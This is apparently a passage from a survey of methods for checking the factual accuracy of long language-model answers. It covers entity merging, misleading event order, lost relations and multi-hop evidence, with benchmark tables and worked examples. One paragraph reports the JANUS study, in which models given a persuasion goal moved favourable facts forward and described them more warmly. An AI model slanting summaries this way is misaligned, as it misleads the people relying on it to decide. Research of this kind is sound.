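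FActScore accepts support from either page and gives 4/4. D-FActScore puts all four claims in one group, because nothing in the text suggests two people. The engineer's page supports three of the claims and the painter's page supports two, so D-FActScore links the group to the engineer and gives 3/4. If the text had said that "another Ilse Korvan, a painter" won the prize, that claim would form its own group, and the score would be 4/4.

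### How often models merged people

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. For each name, a search program retrieved five passages, and a language model wrote a biography using only those. The passages kept their titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", which often showed that they were about different people.

Three freelance fact-checkers then annotated 300 of the biographies, 100 from each of three models. They worked out how many people each text seemed to describe, linked each apparent person to a Wikipedia page, and checked about 21 claims per biography. They also checked each claim separately for an ordinary FActScore.

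| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap | People a reader would count | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are averages per biography. Llama's texts almost always read as the life of one person but drew on facts about 1.7 people on average. In one published example, a biography of the explorer John Hemming gave him the school of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third. The biography scored 100 per cent on FActScore and 71 per cent on D-FActScore.

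The choice of score also changes which model looks better. Llama scored 2.9 points higher than Tulu on FActScore but 4.8 points lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which kept each claim accurate, while Tulu copied less but was better at telling different people apart.

On the 30 biographies that two people annotated, the annotators agreed on how many people the text seemed to describe for 90 per cent of Llama's and Tulu's texts and all of ChatGPT's. They agreed less on whether the evidence supported a claim. For Llama, agreement was only 74 per cent, so its D-FActScore is less certain than reporting it to a decimal place suggests.

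An automated version that used GPT-3.5 for splitting and grouping and ChatGPT for checking ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did. But it was too lenient. It gave Llama a D-FActScore of 86.4, so the gap between Llama's two scores was 8.9 points instead of 16.4. The grouping doesn't seem to be the main cause, since the automated count of apparent people was within 0.1 of the human average for every model.

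The team also used the automated version to score biographies for all 500 names. A version of Llama with 70 billion parameters did only slightly better than the one with 13 billion. Showing the models sample biographies that handled an ambiguous name correctly did not reliably help.

Some of the gap between the two scores may not come from merging different people, since ChatGPT kept nearly everyone apart and still lost 6.2 points. One possible reason is that D-FActScore rejects a true claim if the linked page omits it. This effect can be large. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), checking biography claims against only the subject's own Wikipedia article lowered precision by about 20 points for methods that write long answers, and changed how the methods ranked.

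D-FActScore would not help much with checking an ownership chain. It assumes that each claim is about one person, but "A owns 30 per cent of T" is about two companies and would fit in either company's group. The link from P to A might be on A's page and the link from A to T on T's page, so checking a group against one page would miss a link. Even if the program identified every company correctly, it would not add A's 30 per cent to B's 25. The experiment shows that a checker can miss a wrong bridge entity, but it doesn't test whether a checker can connect facts through a correct one.

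### MontageLie: true events in a false order

Two facts can concern the right people and still mislead if the text puts them in the wrong order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, use this example:

1. Mike hits his girlfriend, Amy.
2. The couple separate.
3. Amy sees a film with another man, John.

If a text tells the third event first, readers will probably think that Amy's evening with John provoked Mike's violence. All three statements are still true, but the order shifts part of the blame to Amy.

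The team built a test of 1,303 such cases and named it MontageLie, after the film technique of rearranging real scenes to create a new meaning. Each case starts with a source text, which is a television transcript or book passage, and an accurate summary of it. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260.

GPT-4o-mini listed the events of each summary in chronological order, and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new story from the shuffled list. When given the whole list, it often failed to keep the false order, so the researchers gave it one event at a time and told it that each had happened after all the previous ones. They also told it not to add phrases such as "following that". The text therefore rarely states the false order, and readers infer it from the sequence of sentences.

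A measure called the shuffle degree sets the difficulty. It is the share of all pairs of events that are in the wrong order:

$$\text{ShuffleD}=\frac{\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where *n* is the number of events. A story with three events has three pairs, so it can take only four values:

| Order of telling | Pairs in the wrong order | Shuffle degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
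| 1, 3, 2 or 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2, 3, 1 or 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the false story about Amy, the events are in the order 3, 1, 2. The third event wrongly comes before the other two, so the shuffle degree is 2/3.

A lower shuffle degree makes a false story harder to detect, because it stays closer to the truth. Zheng and colleagues wrote one false version of each summary at each of four levels:

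| Level | Shuffle degree | Wrong pairs in a ten-event story (out of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80–0.90 | 36–40 |
| Medium | 0.55–0.65 | 25–29 |
| Hard | 0.30–0.40 | 14–18 |
| Extreme | 0.05–0.15 | 3–6 |

The example about Amy falls between the easy and medium levels, so it would not appear in the test. A summary needs at least five events for shuffling to produce all four levels.

Honest writers also tell events out of order, as in a flashback, so the team had the model rewrite each true and false version with a different narrative technique while keeping its meaning. Each case therefore has two true texts and eight false ones, and a checker can't succeed just by comparing the order of sentences.

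Two annotators, one of them an author of the paper, examined 200 of the false stories. At each level, they judged that at least 96 per cent differed in meaning from the original summary and at least 98 per cent kept the events intact. A change in meaning can be harmless. For example, swapping two unrelated scenes from a television episode changes the account without implying anything false about why things happened.

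### Why finer splitting did worse

Zheng and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that a checker gives a randomly chosen true text a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. They report it as a percentage, so random guessing would score 50 and a perfect checker 100.

| Checker | What it judges | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (GPT-4o-mini) | Single claims | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
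| SummaC-Conv | Single sentences | 56.54 | 56.02 | 55.17 | 55.68 | 55.85 |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected, because it ignores the order of claims. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, scored almost 14 points higher when it read the whole text.

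The two tools that judge whole sentences scored about 5 or 6 points higher than FActScore. Zheng and colleagues think this is because sentences are larger units. "Amy broke up with Mike after he hit her" gives the order of events, which is lost if a splitter turns it into "Amy broke up with Mike" and "Mike hit Amy".

The scores by level cast doubt on that explanation. A checker that detects order should do worse as the shuffles become smaller, and GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 10 points from the easy level to the extreme one. AlignScore's results barely changed. ROUGE, a much older measure that only counts shared words and phrases, also stayed steady, at about 54. Much of the sentence tools' lead may come from differences in wording between the original summaries and the stories GPT-4o-mini wrote.

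Even judges that read the whole text could do poorly. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 58.7, and the smallest models were close to 50. The instructions may have held the better models back. In their published prompts, Zheng and colleagues asked the judges to rate from 1 to 5 whether the text contained only statements that follow from the source. The prompt does not mention the order of events, so a judge that followed it literally could give a reordered story the top score.

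### DoveScore's separate check of order

Zheng and colleagues' own checker, DoveScore, judges facts and their order separately. It has three parts, and GPT-4o-mini runs all of them.

- **Decomposer.** It splits the text into event facts, which happen at some point in time, and descriptive facts, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", which don't.
- **Fact checker.** It checks each fact alone against the source.
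- **Sorter.** It takes the event facts that passed and puts them in chronological order twice, once according to the source and once according to the text under review.

The final score is

$$\text{DoveScore}=\alpha\,S_E\,S_{EO}+(1-\alpha)\,S_D$$

where *S<sub>E</sub>* is the share of event facts that are correct, *S<sub>D</sub>* is the same share for descriptive facts, and *S<sub>EO</sub>* is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the sorter's two lists. The weight *α* is the share of all the facts that are events.

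Zheng and colleagues work through a version of the false story that also calls Amy beautiful. It has three event facts and one descriptive fact, so *α* is 3/4. All four facts are correct, and the shuffle degree is 2/3:

$$\tfrac34\times 1\times\tfrac13+\tfrac14\times 1=0.5$$

Factual precision for the same text would be 4/4.

DoveScore averaged 65.25 on MontageLie, 14.8 points above FActScore with the same language model and 8.6 above AlignScore, the best existing tool that splits a text. It scored only 1.0 point above GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text. At the extreme level, DoveScore fell to 57.87, behind both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B. An advantage of DoveScore over whole-text rating is that its parts show whether a text failed on its facts or on its order.

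The result on slight shuffles is weak partly because the formula gives every pair of events equal weight. In a story with ten events and no descriptive facts, swapping two neighbouring events puts one pair out of 45 in the wrong order and lowers the score from 1 to 0.98. If the swap reverses who started a fight, it can mislead readers more than a wrong detail would, yet one false event would lower the score further, to 0.9.

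The sorter can also make mistakes, and Zheng and colleagues say it is the part that most needs research. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a clue about where the difficulty lies. It tested how well language models identify the time relation between two events in a story. Almost 89 per cent of the correct answers followed from two other relations, as when one event precedes a second and the second precedes a third. Models seldom got both of those relations right and the answer wrong. Such cases were most common for DeepSeek, but made up only 4.4 per cent of its errors on events two or more sentences apart. The models mostly failed to read the order from the text, and had much less trouble combining two relations.

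Getting the order right does not guarantee getting the causes right either. DoveScore would give full marks to the earlier text about the Veldhaven flood and Korvan's retirement as long as the flood came first, even though the text misleads readers about why she retired. Chiang and Lee acknowledge a related gap in D-FActScore. Their example is a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because no mountain in Japan is higher than Mount Fuji. Both facts are true, but the second does not explain the first.

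DoveScore would give the ownership paragraph the same score as factual precision. "A owns 30 per cent of T" describes a lasting relationship, so the decomposer should treat it as a descriptive fact, and when every fact is descriptive, *α* is 0 and the formula reduces to factual precision. MontageLie doesn't test entity chains either. Its true and false versions have the same characters and differ only in their timeline, whereas ownership links lead to the same conclusion in whatever order a text lists them.

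### Whole-text judging and newer models

The models in both experiments are old. Chiang and Lee's date from 2023, and GPT-4o-mini, the best judge on MontageLie, from July 2024. No one appears to have published a rerun of either experiment with 2026 models, so it is unclear how well they would do. They would probably beat 64 on MontageLie, particularly if asked about order.

The closest recent test is *LongNovel* (2026), in which models including GPT-5.2-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-v4-flash look for errors in summaries of novels. Its eight types of error include mistakes about time and cause, but also wrong names, wrong numbers and invented events, which a claim-by-claim check could catch. The main scores combine all eight types, so they do not separately measure how well a model detects a reordered story.

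Better evidence exists on the general choice between judging a whole answer and judging its claims. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave four models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked them to label the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. In one prompt, Zhang told the models to list the candidate's claims and check each against the reference, and in another to assess the answer as a whole. The table gives the accuracy of whole-answer judging minus that of claim-by-claim judging, in percentage points, on three sets of 200 questions.

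| Judge | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-4.6 | −0.5 | +7.25 | +1.75 |
| Sonnet-4.6 | −3.0 | +9.5 | +3.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.0 | +15.5 | +7.0 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | −3.25 | +14.75 | +4.0 |

Listing claims worked slightly better on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are mostly common misconceptions that contradict the reference. In ASQA and QAMPARI, the faulty answers leave out half of what the reference contains. Every claim in such an answer can be true, so a judge that checks only those claims won't detect the omission. Omission resembles false order because no single claim contains the fault.

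Splitting can still help if the judge splits the reference. When Zhang had three of the models list its claims and look for each one in the candidate, accuracy on ASQA rose to between 87 and 98 per cent, well above the accuracy of judging whole answers.

The ranking depends on what counts as a fault. Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers by hand and was more forgiving of omissions. By those labels, claim-by-claim judging did better for all three models, but only by one or two answers. All of these judges were also given the full answer while checking its claims, unlike FActScore's checker. The study didn't test answers that merge different people or reorder events.

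Another option is to ask a model directly whether a text would mislead someone. *FACTWASH* (2026) tried this on notes that AI systems save for later use, which sometimes state hearsay as fact. In one set of real notes, a human labeller flagged 20 as misleading, and the model missed 14 of them. Its explanations show that it approved these notes after checking that they kept the main claim. Switching from haiku-4.5 to the stronger sonnet-5 reduced the problem but did not remove it. The test used only one wording of the question, and another might work better.

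MontageLie's stories are artificial, but current models also rearrange true facts in ordinary work. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a product, course or policy and asked for a short summary to help someone decide. They then repeated the request with a goal added, such as increasing enrolment. The models rarely dropped facts, but they tended to move the favourable ones forward and describe them more warmly. The rate at which a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one rose by 17 percentage points for DeepSeek v4 in its thinking mode and by 6 for GPT-5.4. DoveScore would not detect this change, because facts about a product or a course have no chronological order to check.

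## Relations lost when an answer is split into facts

MontageLie's stories mislead readers through what they imply. Ordinary answers often state a relation outright, with a word such as "because", "unless" or "afterwards", and the splitter drops it. Three recent tools try to prevent this. VeriFact repairs the list of claims after splitting, TriQua attaches context to each claim, and ElementCheck leaves most sentences whole.

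### Counting what the splitter drops

*VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer which said that the price of gold could fall by 20 to 50 per cent or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE, which checks each claim by searching Google, extracted "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more" and left out the condition. Checking that claim means searching for evidence of a forecast the answer never made. The answer also used the word "making" to connect a cause to its effect, and none of the claims SAFE extracted included that connection.

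To find out how common such losses are, the team ran SAFE's splitter on answers from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B to 14 real user prompts. Four annotators then checked all 451 extracted claims for two faults. A claim is incomplete if it needs more context to mean what the answer meant. A relation is missing if the answer connects two events or statements but no claim includes the connection.

The annotators found that 12.68 per cent of the claims, or about 57, were incomplete. Of these, 51 per cent had lost a condition, as in the gold example. Another 38 per cent contained an ambiguous name or term, and 6 per cent lacked the second item in a comparison. Decontextualisation mostly replaces vague references with names, so it is aimed at the ambiguous claims and can easily miss the lost conditions.

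Liu and colleagues found an average of 1.24 missing relations per answer, against 24.5 extracted claims. The audit in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* found far fewer, about one for every five answers, but some of those answers were biographies, and its annotators had no help in spotting gaps. In Liu and colleagues' study, a program compared each claim with the answer, marked the longest stretch of text they shared, and listed any words that no claim had covered. The annotators only had to decide whether those words signalled a relation.

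Suppose an answer reads, "The Maren Barrier opened in 1994. Afterwards, insurers cut premiums in Veldhaven." A splitter lists the opening and the cut in premiums. The word "Afterwards" is left over, so an annotator can see that a time relation is missing.

Now suppose the answer reads: "Korvan designed the Maren Barrier. The Maren Barrier protects Veldhaven." The two extracted claims cover every word, so checking for leftover words would not show that the conclusion, that Korvan designed the barrier protecting Veldhaven, is missing. The figure of 1.24 therefore counts only relations that the answer states.

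The study also looked for only two of the four broad classes of relation in the Penn Discourse Treebank, a standard catalogue of the ways in which statements connect. Liu and colleagues kept time and "contingency", which covers cause and condition, because they found that most of the important losses were in those classes. Neither class includes chains of ownership or kinship. The splitter in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* uses a wider list that includes membership and "X is part of Y", but it looks for these relations within one sentence at a time.

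### VeriFact's repair step

VeriFact starts with SAFE's list of claims. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen 2.5-32B) then look for the two faults the annotators looked for, incomplete claims and missing relations. VeriFact treats a fault as real if any of the three reports it, because a single model is unreliable. Agreement between single models and the annotators averaged 0.33 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Together the three models caught 89 per cent of the incomplete claims and 85 per cent of the missing relations. They also raise false alarms, which the team accepts because rewriting a claim that was already fine usually does no harm.

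A model then adds the missing context to each incomplete claim, in as few words as possible, and writes a new claim for each missing relation. In the example above, the new claim would be "Insurers cut premiums in Veldhaven after the Maren Barrier opened."

Liu and colleagues compared VeriFact with four other splitters, including the ones used by Factcheck-GPT and VERIFY, two checkers with the same general design. They chose answers on which SAFE had made many mistakes, so the error rates are much higher than in the first study.

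| Splitter | Incomplete claims | Missing relations per answer | Human-written claims covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.4% | 0.86 | 60.0% |
| SAFE | 56.7% | 1.22 | 77.5% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 41.7% | 1.46 | 72.5% |
| VERIFY | 43.4% | 0.51 | 78.7% |
| VeriFact | 22.5% | 0.76 | 87.1% |

With its repairs, VeriFact missed over a third fewer relations than SAFE. VERIFY missed even fewer because it writes fewer, longer claims, which keep more of the answer's wording together.

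GPT-4o, one of VeriFact's three models, counted the faults in the table using the same instructions that VeriFact uses to find them. This probably favours VeriFact slightly. But a version that used only Qwen did almost as well, with 26.7 per cent of claims incomplete and 0.78 relations missing, so using GPT-4o in both roles explains little of the gain.

The last column comes closest to testing for lost conclusions. The annotators could add claims they thought were missing, and GPT-4o counted a human-written claim as covered only if a single extracted claim supported it. If an annotator had written "Korvan designed a structure that protects Veldhaven", a list with only the two links would not have covered it. The results do not show how many such claims the annotators wrote.

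Incomplete claims also distort verdicts. When Liu and colleagues checked claims before and after human annotators filled in what was missing, the verdict changed for 24.9 per cent of them. Far fewer claims were supported, and more were contradicted. A checker that leaves claims incomplete will therefore tend to overrate answers.

For the ownership paragraph about company T, VeriFact's result depends on the wording. If the paragraph ends "P therefore controls T", the word "therefore" may be left over after the split, and VeriFact could add a claim that P controls T because it controls A and B. If the paragraph stops after the four shareholdings, nothing is left over, so VeriFact adds nothing. The false ending, "T has no controlling owner", is already a complete claim, so VeriFact has nothing to repair. Liu and colleagues warn that these repairs may also be too slow for real-time checking because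 they require running several models over every answer.

### TriQua's triples and qualifiers

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) begin *TriQua* by noting that short claims lose context, but a claim that keeps all its context fails completely if one detail is wrong. Their example is a sentence giving France's population in 2026 as 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. If a checker judges this sentence as one claim and the year is wrong, the correct figure gets no credit.

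TriQua writes the core of each fact as a triple, in the form (subject, relation, object), and attaches each further detail as a labelled qualifier. The sentence "Korvan graduated from Delft in 1983 and designed the Maren Barrier" becomes:

- (Korvan, graduated from, Delft) – (time, 1983)
- (Korvan, designed, the Maren Barrier)

A language model checks each triple together with its qualifiers and, if the fact fails, copies out the parts that were wrong. The score counts every core triple as one unit and every qualifier as another:

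$$\text{TriQuaScore}=\frac{\text{supported units}}{\text{all units}}$$

The example has three units. Korvan's encyclopedia page gives 1986 as the year of graduation, so the date fails the check and the score is 2/3. A checker that judged each line as a whole would give a score of 1/2.

Repeated units count once. From a sentence saying that the footballer Ronaldo won two trophies with Corinthians, TriQua may produce one triple for each trophy, both with the qualifier "played for Corinthians". The two triples and the shared qualifier count as three units, since the sentence contains three pieces of information.

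The format can record the condition that SAFE lost from the gold answer, as a qualifier on the predicted fall in price, along with causes, places and sources. It can also preserve some two-hop facts. TriQua's instructions require the model to identify vague nouns with details from the text, so "Korvan designed a barrier that protects Veldhaven" should yield the triple (the barrier designed by Korvan, protects, Veldhaven). That triple is false if Korvan's barrier protects some other town, whereas the careless split described earlier would miss the error.

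Longer structures do not fit. A qualifier may modify only the core triple and never another qualifier, a rule that TriQua takes from the public database Wikidata to avoid ambiguity. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger illustrate it with a sentence in which Apple announces a product line, according to a press release published on Monday. Monday is the date of the press release, so it needs a triple of its own:

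- (Apple, announced, new product line) – (according to, a press release)
- (the press release, published on, Monday)

The press release has become a bridge entity between two facts that TriQua checks separately. An ownership chain comes apart in the same way. Take the sentence "P controls T through A, which owns 30 per cent of T, and B, which owns 25 per cent":

- (P, controls, T) – (through, A) – (through, B)
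- (A, owns 30 per cent of, T)
- (B, owns 25 per cent of, T)

The first fact depends on the other two, but the format cannot record this, and no step adds 30 and 25. If B owns only 15 per cent, the group's total is 45 per cent and P does not control T. If the checker rejects B's stake and accepts the rest, the text still scores 4/5.

TriQua instructs the model to extract only explicit information, so its list of facts omits conclusions that the text leaves unstated. Two judge models found that at least 98 per cent of the extracted facts followed from the source text, even for long answers about abstract subjects. That test checks only the facts on the list, so it cannot detect a relation that was left out.

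### Human scores that share the assumption

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested the score on 157 ChatGPT biographies from the original FActScore study, which already had human scores. They ran TriQua with five language models. Its scores had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.91 with the human scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and differed from them by about 8 percentage points on average. The correlations were nearly as high for two rival methods, at 0.86 to 0.90 for RefChecker, which uses plain triples, and 0.88 to 0.89 for VeriScore, which extracts sentences with their details intact.

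These correlations depend on what the human score measures, and like the automatic scores, it is an average over atomic claims. Min and colleagues had an older language model, InstructGPT, split each biography into claims one sentence at a time. Experts revised the claims, splitting them further in 18 per cent of cases and merging them in 34 per cent. Other annotators then judged the claims, and their verdicts gave the score. *OpenFActScore* says the annotators "mirrored the FActScore setup manually".

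A high correlation with annotators' scores therefore can't show whether a tool detects false implications. If a biography's sentences are each true but together imply something false, a tool that averages claims scores the biography 1.0 and agrees perfectly with the annotators. A tool that detected the false implication and scored the biography 0.8 would count as less accurate.

When people label the same units that a metric counts, the validation data can share the metric's assumption in this way. Labels on whole claims avoid this problem. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger used such labels in a test on 281 claims from HoVer, a collection of multi-hop claims. They supplied the evidence, so the methods did not have to search for it. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

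| Language model | Claim judged whole | VeriScore | TriQua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83.9 | 83.6 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 85.2 | 83.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 84.4 | 81.5 | 78.2 |
| GLM-5 | 83.3 | 81.2 | 78.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.9 | 82.3 | 79.3 |

With all five models, TriQua matched the human scores for biographies better than VeriScore did. On multi-hop claims, it did worse than VeriScore with all five, and judging each claim whole worked better than either method. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger suggest that sentences preserve the "linguistic bridges" that multi-hop reasoning needs.

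Strictness may matter more than lost links, though. In this test, TriQua rejects a whole claim if any part fails. The team examined 50 supported claims that TriQua had wrongly rejected, from a larger collection in which HoVer claims are a minority. They blamed excessive strictness for 20 of the errors and faulty splitting for only 4. Another 23 came from flaws in the original claims, which TriQua was arguably right to reject.

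### ElementCheck's rule for splitting

ElementCheck, the 2026 checker from Wang and colleagues, decides for each sentence whether splitting it is worthwhile. A language model first lists the pairs of entities that the sentence explicitly connects. A program then turns the list into a small graph, with entities as points and pairs as lines between them. The lines have no labels, but the checker is also always given the full sentence.

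The decision depends on two properties of the graph. A graph is disconnected if it falls into separate parts. Its diameter is the number of steps between the two entities that are furthest apart, taking the shortest route. ElementCheck checks a sentence in pieces if

$$\operatorname{diameter}>3\quad\text{or the graph is disconnected},$$

and otherwise judges it whole.

"Korvan designed the Maren Barrier, which protects Veldhaven" contains two pairs, Korvan–Maren Barrier and Maren Barrier–Veldhaven. These form a connected graph with a diameter of 2, so ElementCheck searches for the whole sentence, reads ten search snippets and returns a single verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". If the snippets mention the designer but not the town, the verdict will probably be "not enough evidence". ElementCheck does not search again, because it runs a second search only for sentences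 it checks in pieces.

**A long chain.** "P controls K, which controls L, which controls M, which controls T" has four pairs and a diameter of 4, so ElementCheck judges each pair separately. The first verdicts might be:

| Pair | Verdict |
|---|---|
| P–K | Supported |
| K–L | Supported |
| L–M | Not enough evidence |
| M–T | Supported |

If any pair were refuted, the sentence would be refuted, and if all four were supported, it would pass. Here one pair is uncertain, so ElementCheck rewrites it as the claim "L controls M", runs a new search and judges that claim. If the new evidence supports it, the sentence passes. This is sound because the sentence is true exactly when all four links are.

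The re-check is less reliable when several connected pairs are uncertain. ElementCheck groups them, but it tells the model to write one claim that covers the most important missing information. In a published example, a sentence claimed that a week of eating varied vegetables could boost the immune system, improve the skin and help digestion. The first check found too little evidence for any of its five pairs. The rewritten claim mentioned only digestion, a new search found support for it, and ElementCheck passed the whole sentence. Similarly, if K–L and L–M were both uncertain, the chain could pass with one link unchecked.

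### What the graph contributes

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of each part with GPT-4o-mini. They used balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on supported sentences and accuracy on all others, so guessing scores 50. Adding the re-check without the routing rule raised balanced accuracy from 55.3 to 70.5 and the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16 to 52 per cent. Switching the rule on cut the share of sentences needing a re-check from 59 to 21 per cent, and balanced accuracy rose slightly, to 71.3.

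The rule therefore saves a lot of work, but the shape of the graph may not be a good guide to which sentences need splitting. When the team checked the same number of sentences in pieces but chose them by length, by number of entities or at random, balanced accuracy was less than one point lower in each case. In another test, deleting half of the entity pairs at random made almost no difference, presumably because the model could still read the full sentence, but adding false pairs lowered balanced accuracy by 8 to 10 points.

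Long chains are also uncommon within single sentences. Only 8 per cent of the sentences in the team's data had a connected graph with a diameter above 3, while 29 per cent had a disconnected graph. Most of the sentences that ElementCheck checks in pieces therefore contain loosely related facts rather than a long chain.

For the main comparison, the team built a benchmark of 5,020 sentences from 380 long answers and added two smaller scientific benchmarks. They scored each checker by multiplying its balanced accuracy by its coverage, the share of sentences for which it returned a usable verdict. ElementCheck had the highest average score with each of five language models. It scored 52.4 with GPT-4o-mini, against 51.6 for SAFE, and 65.9 with Qwen3-235B, against 54.1 for VeriScore.

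Coverage accounts for much of that lead. On 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck, VeriScore and FaStfact all covered, ElementCheck and VeriScore separated supported sentences from the rest about equally well (73.8 and 74.4). When they also had to distinguish refuted sentences from unproven ones, ElementCheck scored 57.1 and VeriScore 51.8. VeriFact's repairs worked about as well as ElementCheck's approach, averaging 69.6 against 68.8 at separating supported sentences from the rest when both tools checked the same sentences with GPT-4o-mini.

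The benchmark has the same kind of blind spot as the human scores for biographies. Wang and colleagues started with 6,953 claims that people had extracted and checked, and had GPT-5.1 look for a single sentence in the answer that contained or supported each one. After up to five attempts per claim, they discarded the 1,045 that had no match. Some of these may simply have been hard to match. But any claim that combined two sentences was also likely to be discarded, because neither sentence supports it alone, and missing a discarded claim doesn't lower a checker's score.

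### Chains that run across sentences

The ownership paragraph is an example of a chain spread over several sentences. ElementCheck also treats numbers as entities, but the table leaves out the percentages for simplicity.

| Sentence | Pair in its graph |
|---|---|
| P owns 60 per cent of A. | P–A |
| P owns 60 per cent of B. | P–B |
| A owns 30 per cent of T. | A–T |
| B owns 25 per cent of T. | B–T |
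| T has no controlling owner. | None that includes P, A or B |

ElementCheck rewrites each sentence to make sense on its own, then draws a separate graph for each one. It never joins these graphs. A program that did would find two routes from P to T, one through A and one through B. The first four sentences can all pass, and the false fifth one is sent to a search engine without them.

If one sentence stated all the shareholdings, they would appear in one graph, but P and T would still not form a pair because the sentence does not connect them directly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that working sentence by sentence only partly handles facts that depend on longer passages.

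Joining the graphs would be fairly easy, since the same names appear in several of them. Choosing which routes to turn into claims would be harder. An answer that mentions 30 entities has 435 pairs of them, and most of the routes between them don't lead to a conclusion that a reader would draw.

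## Evidence spread over several passages

A checker that extracts every claim correctly must still find evidence for each one. Some claims need joint evidence, which means two or more passages that support the claim together but not individually. The earlier claim that Korvan designed a structure protecting Veldhaven is an example.

How often a claim needs several pieces of evidence depends on the claims being checked. For *MiniVer-V* (2026), a test on 195 claims about short videos, annotators picked the smallest set of evidence that settled each claim. The median set had three pieces, and one piece was enough for only 16 per cent of the claims. *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used Wikipedia claims that had already been split into smaller claims, and the smallest sufficient groups averaged 1.3 sentences.

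### The passage that the question does not name

*Verification Without Sufficiency*, by the independent researcher Randhir Kumar, tests whether a question-answering program can recognise the passages it needs by looking at them one at a time. Many such programs retrieve a batch of passages, score each one, and discard those with low scores before a language model writes the answer.

One test question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. Answering it takes two passages. The first, about *Kiss and Tell*, shows that the actress was Shirley Temple, and the second, about Temple, gives the position. The question includes the title *Kiss and Tell* but doesn't mention Temple, who is the bridge entity, so a program that compares each passage with the question can easily keep the first passage and discard the second, which contains the answer.

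Kumar scored the passages with an entailment model, which estimates how likely it is that a passage, if true, makes a given statement true. Because the model needs a statement, a set of rules turned each question into one with a vague answer, such as "a person directed Inception". A second version filled in the correct answer. No real question-answering system could use that version, but it shows the most that better wording could achieve. It is also closer to fact-checking, because a claim already states its answer.

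The test used 500 questions from each of three multi-hop collections. Each question came with 10 or 20 candidate passages, and answering it usually required two or three of them. For comparison, Kumar ran the same program on 300 questions from SQuAD, a collection in which one passage contains the whole answer. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a needed passage scores higher than an unneeded one.

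| Question set | Answer left vague | Answer filled in |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (single-hop) | 0.927 | 0.951 |
| HotpotQA | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| MuSiQue | 0.560 | 0.632 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.523 | 0.614 |

The paper's abstract contrasts 0.643 on HotpotQA with 0.951 on SQuAD, but these numbers come from different versions of the statements. When both datasets use the same version, the gap is 0.284 with the answer left vague and 0.282 with it filled in. Filling in the answer hardly narrows the gap, because the HotpotQA statement still depends on both passages.

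As expected, the passage with the answer was also harder to pick out than the passage without it. On HotpotQA questions like the one about *Kiss and Tell*, the entailment model had an AUC of only 0.605 for the passage with the answer, compared with 0.695 for the other. A simpler score, similarity of meaning between question and passage, did better overall but had the same bias (0.796 against 0.927). On questions that compare two named things, the similarity score's bias disappeared, and its AUC was about 0.97 for both kinds of passage.

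### Ruling out other explanations

Kumar checked seven other possible causes of the low scores.

| Possible cause | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The entailment model is too small | Three models, with 44, 184 and 435 million parameters | AUC of 0.590, 0.668 and 0.543 |
| The statement is badly worded | Fill in the correct answer | AUC on HotpotQA rises only from 0.643 to 0.669 |
| The cut-off is too strict | Lower it to a probability of 0.10 | The filter still rejects 84% of needed passages that contain the answer |
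| The similarity model is unusual | Try three of them | All favour the passage without the answer, by 0.107 to 0.150 |
| The test for "contains the answer" is wrong | Try three definitions | The bias changes by at most 0.007 |
| The answering model had a poor prompt | Try a second prompt | Scores fall, but the one-at-a-time filter still comes last |
| Longer text scores higher | Compare pairs of passages | The shortest pairs score highest |

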